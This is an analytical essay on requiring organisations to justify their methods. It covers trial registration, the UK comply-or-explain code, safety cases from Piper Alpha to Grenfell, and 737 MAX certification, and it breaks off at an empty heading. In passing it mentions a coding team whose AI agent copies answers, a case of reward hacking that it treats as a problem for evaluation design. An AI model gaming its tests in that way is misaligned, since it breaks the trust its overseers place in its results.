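*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publishing the results.

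The most direct evidence for registration comes from within the later group of 25 trials. In 12 of them, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials could have looked like successes.

Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations for the fall. The share of trials using placebos, which are easier to beat than existing treatments, hardly changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after. Industry funding was very common in the later trials and would be expected to produce more favourable results. The fall also appears among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack, where 7 of 14 earlier trials reported a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. It therefore does not come simply from a change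 in what researchers measured, although 10 of the 17 earlier benefits were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width.

Even so, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less for new treatments to improve, and the Institute became more involved in designing trials. The later trials were registered before publication, but some may have been registered well after researchers settled on the design, since 18 of the 25 had begun before 2000.

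A wider comparison suggests that the earlier figure, a 57% success rate, is stranger than the later one. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials across medicine, of which 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 57% rate needs explaining because most treatments show no clear benefit in very large trials.

The coding team could borrow the idea with little extra work. Before training its agent, it would record which test for cheating it will report and what score would count as failure. It could still run other tests, but readers would know which one it had chosen in advance.

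### Complying with a code or explaining why not

Britain's Combined Code of corporate governance, in force from the end of 1998, set out how listed companies should run their boards. It recommended, for example, that different people serve as chairman and chief executive, and that directors' contracts run for a year or less. A company could depart from any provision if it explained why in its annual report. Shareholders would decide whether the explanation was good enough.

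Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked the reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 against eight provisions of the Code. Average compliance rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. No comparable group of companies was outside the Code, so the rise alone does not prove that the Code caused the increase. But compliance rose most on two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the previous code. The share of companies whose directors' contracts were short enough to comply rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. Compliance with the provision on audit committees, which the Code had changed only slightly, stayed about the same.

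The explanations were much weaker. In 17% of departures the company gave no reason at all, even though the Code required one. Arcot and colleagues counted an explanation as specific if it mentioned circumstances of the company that a reader could verify. In 1998 the engineering company BBA wrote that it had appointed three new non-executive directors within a year and wanted the board to settle before choosing a senior one. In 1999 Reuters wrote only that it considered such an appointment unnecessary at present. For most provisions, companies gave specific explanations for only about a fifth of their departures. The share with good explanations may be even lower, because Arcot and colleagues did not judge whether the reasons made business sense.

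Companies that departed from the Code tended to repeat the same poor explanation each year until they complied. If writing the explanation had made directors reconsider their arrangements, the text should have changed as the company did. Specific explanations did become more common after 2001, perhaps because the collapse of Enron and WorldCom made investors pay more attention, or because companies with poor explanations had started to comply.

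Shareholders seemed indifferent to companies' explanations, although they had something to gain from reading them. Companies that complied with the Code did not earn significantly higher returns than those that did not, but among the companies that departed from it, returns differed significantly with the quality of the explanation. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the study, discusses problems of monitoring and enforcement, both of which the Code depended on shareholders to do.

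Later developments suggest that companies increasingly found it easier to comply than to explain. In 2014 the regulator found that 94% of companies met every provision or all but one or two, but it still planned to examine the explanations more closely (Hinks 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). *From principles to prosperity*, an opinion piece from the Institute of Directors (IoD), argues that large index funds own shares in too many companies to engage with each one, and that departing from any of the 41 provisions of the 2024 code is now likely to cause a company trouble. The piece proposes that every company explain how it applied the code's principles, even if it complied with every provision.

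The same could happen with an AI rule. If a developer may either use a recommended training method or justify another, and nobody reads justifications with much care or sympathy, most developers will use the recommended method, even after it has gone out of date.

### Why paperwork and practice separate

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. A school or hospital without them would lose support. But following every procedure exactly would often interfere with the work, so staff display the procedures to outsiders, do the work as they think best, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. This doesn't require anyone to lie, since managers and outsiders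 mostly assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

Michael Power applied a related argument to inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors usually cannot check all of an organisation's work, so they check the systems it uses to control that work. This encourages the organisation to produce records that are easy to audit. It might assign the records to a separate office and carry on as before, which is known as decoupling. Or the need for auditable records might change the work itself, so that staff spend their time on whatever produces good records. A reviewer who looks only for differences between the records and the work would miss the second problem, because the two would match.

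British plants that adopted environmental management systems are a good example of the decoupling both writers describe. A study cited by Coglianese and Nash found that these plants kept better records and trained more workers than similar plants, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Other studies in their review found lower pollution at plants with such systems, so decoupling is common but not inevitable.

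The toxics laws are the hardest case for a simple version of the theory. Firms had to write a plan that they were free to ignore, yet their releases fell. Meyer and Rowan's reasoning may explain this, because the pressure to decouple procedure from practice comes from conflict between the two. A plant that finds a way to buy less solvent saves money, so its managers want to follow that part of the plan. The coding team likewise has a commercial reason to fix an agent that copies answers. It has less reason to act on a finding that would delay a launch without improving the product, and in such cases its written justification is most likely to differ from what it does.

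### What the effective duties have in common

The four duties differ in who receives the reasons, when, and whether specialists are involved.

| Duty | Who can check | When | Specialists | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics planning | State officials; in Massachusetts, also an authorised planner | While the firm reviews its production | Planner | Larger falls in reported releases |
| Impact statement | Public, other agencies, courts | Before approval, sometimes after the real choice | Agency's environmental staff | Some projects, by an uncertain amount |
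| Trial registration | Public, journal editors | Before publication, ideally before the trial | None required | Fewer reported benefits, cause uncertain |
| Comply or explain | Shareholders | In the annual report, after the choice | None required | More compliance, few specific explanations |

Publishing reasons is clearly not enough to ensure that they are good, since the poor explanations in British annual reports were public. Disclosure alone also cannot explain why the toxics result differed between plants in states with planning laws and plants in states without them, because both groups had to disclose their releases. Disclosure may still have made planning more effective by giving managers a public figure to improve.

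Outside readers seem to matter more when they can check the facts and act on them. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties for not reporting affected releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. In medicine, many major journals began requiring registration for publication shortly after 2001, so researchers who skipped it risked being unable to publish in them. Shareholders could have objected to a company's explanation but seldom seemed to look at it, whereas an offshore regulator must assess a safety case before accepting it.

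Timing also fits the pattern, since the toxics planners looked for alternatives while the plant could still adopt them, whereas British directors explained arrangements they already had. There is less evidence on internal specialists, and most of it comes from the two agencies Taylor studied and the authorised planners in Massachusetts.

Four cases are not enough to separate the effects of these features, because the toxics laws combined several of them. In 2006, Coglianese and Nash still listed open questions about how detailed planning requirements should be and which kinds of oversight work. Answering them would require comparing similar laws that differ in one respect, such as whether an outsider must certify the plan.

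Managers' attitudes may matter more than any of these features. Coglianese and Nash describe Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, where managers ranged from "true believers" who looked for improvements beyond the law to laggards who resisted even their basic duties, and the more committed managers ran cleaner mills. A rule requiring managers to write a plan cannot make them care about it, although an enforcement action sometimes seems to help. The timber company Louisiana-Pacific introduced its environmental management system after the government sued it over unlawful air pollution, so its later improvements could have come from the system, the lawsuit or both.

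## How do safety-case industries make operators argue for their methods, and does it work?

In safety-case industries, a regulator must accept an operator's argument for its methods before the operator may operate. In Britain this applies to offshore platforms and nuclear plants, among others. Writing a case often uncovers hazards, and regulators' objections sometimes lead to new equipment. Whether safety cases prevent accidents is much less certain, because hardly anyone has compared them with other ways of spending the same money and effort.

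### From a list of hazards to an accepted case

The operator of a gas platform with a compressor near the living quarters would first work out what could go wrong. In one common technique, engineers and operating staff go through the plant section by section and ask what would happen if, say, the pressure rose or the flow reversed. They might find that a worn seal could leak gas into the compressor room.

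They then estimate the risk. If such a leak happens once in ten years, and one leak in 100 catches fire, a fire is expected once in 1,000 years. If the fire would kill ten people, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. The operator repeats the estimate for each control it is considering, such as gas detectors, a better seal or a fire wall.

The operator then argues that these controls are enough. The main claim might be that the crew can survive a compressor fire, which depends on smaller claims that the alarm sounds in time, the escape route stays cool, and the lifeboats launch. Each needs evidence, such as test results or maintenance records. In the 1990s, researchers developed diagrams for setting out such arguments, so that a reader can see which evidence supports which claim (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*). Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety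 Cases offer for patient safety?*, add that a case typically states how safe the system is, by what criteria, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The operator then submits the case. The Health and Safety Executive, in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), describes how its assessors reviewed offshore cases. They usually discussed a concern informally before sending a formal "Issue Note". The operator had to resolve an issue in a level 1 note before the regulator would accept the case, while an issue in a level 2 note might prevent acceptance. The regulator gave the operator a chance to respond before rejecting a case. After a transitional period, operating without an accepted case became illegal.

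After a case is accepted, inspectors use it to decide what to check on the platform, including whether the operator has made the improvements it promised. The operator must also revise the case when it makes major changes. The original offshore rules required a new submission every three years, and rules introduced in 2005 replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

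British operators usually have to show that they have made risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standard interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

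Suppose a fire wall would cut the chance of a compressor fire that would kill 10 people from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 5,000. It would prevent 10 × (0.001 − 0.0002) = 0.008 deaths a year, or 0.2 over a 25-year life. If the operator values each prevented death at £2 million, a round figure close to the one British officials use, the wall is worth £400,000 but costs £600,000.

The wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to build it under the ALARP test, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. No court has fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance mentions a suggestion, from a 1980s public inquiry into a nuclear power station, that employers should spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers. By that standard, the operator would have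 to build the wall unless it cost more than £1.2 million.

The answer depends heavily on the operator's own estimate of the risk. If its engineers put the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the wall still prevents four fires in five, the benefit falls to £40,000. The wall then costs 15 times what it is worth, so the operator can reasonably leave it out. Few platforms have had enough fires to show which estimate is right, so a regulator has to examine the operator's reasoning.

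Regulators limit this freedom. They generally expect operators to follow established good practice whatever the calculation shows, and they treat some risks as intolerable however much it would cost to reduce them. For workers, the Health and Safety Executive has put the limit of tolerable risk at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year.

### Windscale and Piper Alpha

The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to Habli and colleagues. A reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire in 1957, and two years later Parliament passed a law requiring commercial nuclear operators to hold a licence. Britain's early nuclear power stations varied considerably, which made it hard to write one detailed rulebook for them all. Nuclear licences now require operators to produce safety cases for every stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning, and to review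 them periodically.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers there started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire, which killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Occidental, the platform's owner, had a permit system meant to ensure that the night shift knew about the missing valve, but staff did not follow it properly, and this decoupling of procedure from practice had fatal results. Government inspectors had visited the platform shortly before the disaster and missed the weaknesses that mattered. Cullen recommended that operators should have to show that each installation as a whole was safe, and that the Health and Safety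 Executive should take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

### The 1995 offshore evaluation

The new rules took effect in May 1993, and operators submitted safety cases for all 216 existing installations by the November deadline. The Health and Safety Executive published its interim evaluation two years later, drawing on five studies. It ran two of them using its own assessment records and paid researchers at Aberdeen University to run the other three, partly so that companies would speak frankly.

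The Aberdeen researchers questioned managers at 16 companies that operated oil and gas platforms and five that owned drilling rigs. Nine of the 21 companies said the rules had directly influenced how they managed safety. About seven of these had developed a safety management system in response, and two had changed an existing one. Of the other 12 companies, ten named Cullen's report as the main influence. Their answers don't clearly count against safety cases, because the rules put Cullen's recommendations into law and some companies had acted in anticipation.

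Managers mostly liked the approach. Many said estimating risks had helped them rank hazards and spend money on the worst ones, and some had found risks they hadn't known about. One said the rules "forced us to go back to first principles". Managers also complained about paperwork. Drilling companies argued that rules written after a fire on a production platform suited their rigs poorly, and one company objected to writing a separate case for each of several identical installations.

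Most companies had hired contractors to do the numerical risk assessment because they lacked the expertise themselves. Many later moved the work in-house, partly because their own specialists understood the company better and would still be there to answer questions. A company that buys its risk estimate from a consultant can get its safety case accepted without its own engineers learning much.

Of 1,102 workers who returned questionnaires, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case for every installation made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. But the workers knew less about the process than their managers did. Almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator, and more than a fifth thought the regulator wrote it.

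#### What the regulator's objections changed

By the end of March 1995 the regulator had issued 13 level 1 and 575 level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of the 588. In a limited sample of cases, about 10% of notes led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it only to supply more information.

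The changes could be substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after the regulator raised the possibility of the mooring system failing completely. Another agreed to add heat protection along the route to a rig's lifeboats. The owner of a third installation, a drilling rig, could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and had not committed to upgrading it, so the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters. The major changes the regulator listed cost from about £10,000 to about £8 million each.

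The rate of one note in ten may understate the effect. Companies knew that the Health and Safety Executive would examine their cases closely, and the regulator suggested that this knowledge could have prompted at least as many improvements as its notes did. This is plausible, and fits the experiments in which people prepared more carefully for a demanding audience, but the regulator could not count improvements that companies made before it saw their cases.

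Timing limited what the objections could achieve. Companies also had to submit design cases for new installations, and some of the 13 arrived too late for the regulator to influence the project much. This was partly because the rules were new and some projects were already well advanced. But the regulator also saw a more lasting difficulty: detailed cases almost always come late, because the details emerge as the design develops. A regulator can ask for a rough case earlier, but if it waits for the details, the design will be finished and the company will not want to change it.

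#### Predicted deaths

The safety cases for 13 installations included estimates of the risk both before and after planned improvements. Predicted deaths across all 13 fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

The regulator calculated these totals by multiplying each worker's estimated chance of death by the number of workers, including those on leave ashore. For example, one steel platform from 1978 had 155 people on board at a time, or 310 counting both shifts. Each worker's estimated risk of death fell from 3.9 to 0.83 in 1,000 a year, so predicted deaths fell from about 1.2 to about 0.26 a year. The figures below show five of the 13 installations.

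| Installation | Start of operation | People on board | Yearly risk of death before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete platform | 1970 | 183 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 0.62 in 1,000 |
| Steel platform | 1978 | 155 | 3.9 in 1,000 | 0.83 in 1,000 |
| Steel platform | 1978 | 214 | 2.2 in 1,000 | 0.52 in 1,000 |
| Steel platform | 1993 | 146 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 0.44 in 1,000 |
| Normally unmanned platform | 1990 | 7 | 5.2 in 1,000 | 5.2 in 1,000 |

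The first three platforms account for 82% of the total reduction. They were old, and their owners were already modifying them substantially, partly for commercial reasons. The 1993 platform is more interesting because its designers probably started work after Piper Alpha, yet its owner still found ways to reduce the estimated risk by more than half.

The companies and their contractors estimated the fall from 4 deaths to 1.19 rather than observing it. The lower figure assumes that they would complete all the planned work and that it would perform as expected. A company also had a reason to present a low final figure to the regulator that would decide whether it could keep operating. The Health and Safety Executive argued that many errors in the estimates would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That would be true of an error that affects both figures equally, such as overstating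 how often gas leaks, but not of optimism about the improvements.

About 8% of the offshore workforce was on the 13 installations. The regulator chose them because their safety cases contained enough data, and did not test whether they were representative of the industry.

#### Costs and credit

By the end of 1995, companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the rules. The regulator had predicted benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion between 1992 and 2006, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, with £1.1 billion from a lower risk of catastrophe. By 1995 companies could quantify very little of this, although all said the rules had brought benefits they could not yet measure.

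It is hard to tell how much of any improvement the safety-case rules caused. The industry spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion in response to Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people, and Cullen's report. The rules accounted for just over half of that, but companies would have done some of the work without them. Other companies acted early because they expected the rules, so counting only changes made after 1993 would understate the rules' effect. Every installation in British waters needed a safety case, so there were no exempt platforms to compare them with, whereas Bennear could compare factories in states with and without planning laws.

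Later accident records do not settle whether safety cases work either. In the 30 years after Piper Alpha, no fire or explosion on a British platform killed nearly as many people. But if such disasters happened once every 25 years on average and nothing had improved, there would still be about a 30% chance of going 30 years without one. Smaller accidents and gas leaks are common enough to show a trend, but their numbers also depend on the age of the platforms, the price of oil and the number of people offshore.

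An operator with an accepted safety case may also fail to maintain the equipment the case describes. The Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that safety-critical equipment was poorly maintained on many of them, though the law required each to have an accepted case.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

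The Nimrod had a recent safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team produced it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss for the government, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ raised too few objections.

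Haddon-Cave thought the main cause was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. People who assume this have little reason to search hard for dangers. They write the safety case to document a conclusion they hold, much as participants in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's experiment defended positions they had already taken.

The engineer Nancy Leveson made this a general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what they already believe. An engineer asked to do this will look for tests the system passed and may explain away the ones it failed. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to look for conditions in which it could cause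 harm.

Her objection is strongest where the writers have a financial interest in the conclusion and the reviewers depend on them for information. It also applies to the calculation in an ALARP argument. An operator that does not want to buy a fire wall has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates, and may choose it without being consciously dishonest.

#### The defenders' replies

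Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who know the system. On this view, the Nimrod loss is evidence against careless cases and weak reviewers rather than against the method. That is a fair reply, but it makes the method hard to fault, because any accident after an accepted case can be blamed on poor writing or review.

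Habli and colleagues, who research safety cases at the University of York, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject some other criticisms, including the claim that engineers only ever write a case at the end of development. Under guidance in place since the 1990s, engineers are supposed to develop the case alongside the system, but the late offshore design cases suggest that they do not always do so.

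Defenders can also point to ways of building opposition into the procedure. Researchers have developed notations for recording counter-arguments beside the relevant claims, and checklists of common fallacies for reviewers. Most importantly, a regulator with the power to refuse a safety case can raise doubts that its writer did not. This is the purpose of independent challenge, meaning review by competent people who did not build the system and can stop it. The offshore regulator's 588 notes are evidence that such review can work, but QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that calling an adviser independent is not enough.

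Habli and colleagues, themselves specialists in the subject, say the evidence that safety cases work is poor. They describe accounts of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Most research has gone into improving notations, software and review methods, while the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work.

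They add that researchers have rarely shown whether other safety activities work either, because the effects are hard to measure. A safety case should therefore be compared with something else the same engineers could do, such as following a detailed standard written for their industry. A company can't easily make this comparison by experiment, since few managers would pay to develop the same system twice. Habli and colleagues suggest starting by closely observing how engineers use safety cases and testing rival explanations of how the cases might help. For example, if the main benefit is that writing the case helps engineers understand their system, software that writes it for them could remove that benefit.

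### Nine hospitals without a regulator

Liberati and colleagues carried out the kind of close observation that Habli and colleagues want. Between 2011 and 2016, nine British hospital sites took part in a programme that asked clinical teams to write safety cases for parts of their work, such as prescribing medicines or handing patients over between shifts. The researchers conducted 143 interviews, spent more than 850 hours watching the teams, and analysed the 13 safety cases the teams produced.

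The teams wrote these cases for their own hospital's executives and board, and no outside regulator read them. The executives and board could not withhold a licence and had many other demands on their budgets.

The first half of the procedure worked fairly well. The teams mapped what happened to patients from one step to the next and found hazards they had not noticed, even in places where they had worked for years. The median case listed 22 hazards or ways the process could fail, and one listed 99. One participant called it "quite an eye-opener" to learn what colleagues actually did.

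The second half mostly failed. None of the 13 safety cases contained a clear claim that the system was safe, backed by a strong argument, and none contained an explicit discussion of whether risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Some teams listed what they had done during the project instead of saying how safe the result was. Part of the reason was that hospital staff lacked expertise and had to learn methods that specialist safety engineers use in other industries.

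But many teams could not honestly have claimed that their system was safe. They had found problems, such as too few staff and computer systems that did not work together, that they could not fix and that sometimes their executives could not fix either. Some teams used the safety case to ask for help instead. One told its board that the team's own processes were unsafe.

The hospital teams' safety cases were almost the opposite of Nimrod's. The teams had no licence to win and hoped that showing danger would bring money and attention, so they wrote openly about what was wrong. Confirmation bias in a safety case may therefore depend on what the writer stands to gain, as well as on the instruction to argue for safety. Regulators face a trade-off, because their power to make companies act on a safety case also gives companies a reason to make it look good.

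Teams' candour about hazards did not guarantee that executives would act. Executives had to choose between hazards that teams had predicted and hazards that had already hurt someone, and the latter usually seemed more urgent. One executive compared this to waiting for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing. Others worried that whichever service happened to have a safety case would get money that a more dangerous service needed. Liberati and colleagues could not determine whether the cases made patients safer, partly because the hospitals' data were inadequate.

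### High-rise buildings in England

England has recently applied the approach to a much larger and less specialised group of organisations. A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. Before the fire, builders could often choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator*. The Building Safety Act 2022 gave the job of checking to a new Building Safety Regulator.

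The regime covers what the Building Safety Regulator calls higher-risk buildings. These have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres high, and either contain at least two homes or are a hospital or care home. Owners of occupied residential blocks must write safety cases. Developers who want to build or alter a higher-risk building must get approval at a series of "gateways", where they justify the design but don't have to write a full safety case.

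#### Safety cases for occupied blocks

The owner or manager of an occupied block must show that they have taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent fire from spreading and the structure from failing. The Building Safety Regulator's *Safety case research* describes the report they submit to the regulator as a summary of the full safety case. If the regulator is satisfied, it issues a building assessment certificate.

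Many of the first reports were poor. Inside Housing reported that the regulator had rejected nearly 75% of cases in early figures. The regulator said a small number of reports did not mention structural failure, and that some applicants had assumed their existing fire risk assessment was enough.

More recent figures are only a little better. Brocade, a website that has published the regulator's answers to freedom of information requests, reports 658 refusals in one article and 1,012 decisions by 19 May 2026 in another, so the regulator had refused about 65%. More than 13,000 registered buildings, most of the total, had not yet had a decision. The regulator told Brocade that it did not hold data on its reasons for refusal, which makes it difficult for other owners to learn from the failures.

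A refusal rate this high could mean that the regulator is identifying dangerous buildings, or that the people responsible for buildings do not know how to write a safety case. Some of those people are residents who manage their own block and have far less expertise than an oil company. In July 2026 the regulator announced a "more proportionate" approach with extra support for residents' groups, according to Fire Safety Matters' *BSR to introduce “more proportionate approach” for HRB assessments* (2026).

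The Building Safety Regulator calls a building assessment certificate a "snapshot" of compliance at the time of assessment, not a guarantee that the building remains safe (*Building Assessment Certificates for higher-risk buildings*).

#### Approval before construction

A developer needs approval at gateway 2 before starting to build. The regulator checks whether the design complies with building regulations, whether the arrangements for managing the project are adequate, and whether the people involved are competent. Gateway 3 comes after construction, when the developer must show that the finished building complies and is safe to occupy.

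Gateway 2 at first caused long delays. Decisions on remediation (work to fix existing buildings) were taking 44 weeks in November 2025, and the regulator approved only 32% of applications, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). City AM's *Building Safety Regulator delays ‘unacceptable’, say peers* reports that a House of Lords committee called the delays "unacceptable", though its chair also described the regulator's creation as "necessary and welcome". Some of the people waiting were living in buildings with known fire risks, so the delays exposed them to those risks for longer.

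The regulator's approval rate then rose quickly, from 71% of the applications it decided in the 12 weeks to 1 May 2026 (*BSR Update*, 2026, from the roofing trade body NFRC) to 82% in the 12 weeks to 1 August (Specification Online, *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments*, 2026).

In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the Building Safety Regulator made 403 decisions and approved 92%. It approved 40 of 42 applications for new buildings and conversions, taking a median of 20 weeks, and 113 of 122 for remediation, taking a median of 32 weeks. The law allows 12 weeks for new buildings and eight for work on existing ones, unless the applicant agrees to an extension. *Latest building control approval application data* (2026), from the construction-cost publisher BCIS, reports that 1,687 applications were still live.

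The approval rate leaves out applications that never reach a decision. Between February and May 2026, the regulator approved 71% of the applications it decided, but another 298 were invalid or withdrawn. NFRC put these at almost half of all submissions. Anyone comparing approval rates over time would also need to know whether the number of invalid or withdrawn applications had changed.

Approvals could be rising because developers have learned to justify their designs properly. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, which gives developers a reason to improve them. It also reorganised in August 2025, setting up a specialist unit for new buildings. But it has been under political pressure to approve more homes, and Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) quotes its acting chief executive on a minimum approval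 target of 65% for work on existing buildings. Such a target gives the regulator some reason to accept weaker arguments, and the published approval rates cannot show whether it has.

Inspections of finished buildings would be better evidence, but by November 2026 no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached final assessment at gateway 3.

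## What happens when outsiders must approve the method itself?

Outside approval can make builders explain and test their methods more thoroughly. But reviewers can only judge what they know about, and they learn most of it from the builder. US regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX without properly understanding software that played a part in two crashes. German bank supervisors approved risk models that later understated how many borrowers would default.

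In both industries, reviewers look at the method as well as the result. They may ask how programmers tested the software, or why a statistician included a variable in a model.

### How an aircraft maker gets a design approved

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply. The manufacturer then proposes a "means of compliance" for each rule, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight test. For example, to show that pilots can control the aircraft after an engine fails, it might propose flying at several weights and speeds with one engine shut down.

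If a design does something in a new way, the FAA can write an issue paper, which records the question and stays open until the FAA and the manufacturer settle it. They can therefore have much of the argument about method before the manufacturer runs the tests. British offshore regulators, by contrast, often saw detailed design cases too late to change much.

The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on how bad a failure could be. A "major" failure, which cuts safety margins or adds noticeably to the crew's work, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The usual limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

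Software doesn't wear out the way a pump does, so engineers can't easily give it a failure rate and instead follow a prescribed process. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
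|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

In an independent check, someone other than the author verifies the work. Level A also requires stricter tests than level C. For example, if a function should act only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, testers at level A must show that changing either condition alone changes the result. At level C, they only have to run every statement in the code at least once.

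All this work shows only that the software meets its requirements. The wider safety assessment of the aircraft covers whether those requirements are sensible. Software can pass at level A and still do something dangerous because its requirements call for it.

The FAA authorises some manufacturers to pick employees who approve work on its behalf, so a Boeing engineer may review a colleague's test report and accept it for the government. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all this work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also often know the technology better than anyone the agency could hire, but they depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

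### The assumptions behind the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their different position also changed how the plane handled. Boeing added a function called MCAS to keep the handling consistent, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

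On two flights, a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)).

MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, but Boeing's engineers had made mistaken assumptions in their safety analysis. They assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a stabiliser problem, counter it with switches on the control column, and cut power to the stabiliser if necessary. Federal guidance allowed the engineers to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

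Boeing expected pilots to recover from an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight, so it classified the failure as major. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure if the fault is rare enough, so MCAS could rely on one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If Boeing had assumed that some pilots would respond too late, it would have classified the failure as catastrophic, and the rules would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor.

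Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not reproduce the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The pilots on the two flights faced several alarms and conflicting airspeed readings at once.

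Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. At first it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not update all the certification documents to reflect the change.

### Who reviewed them

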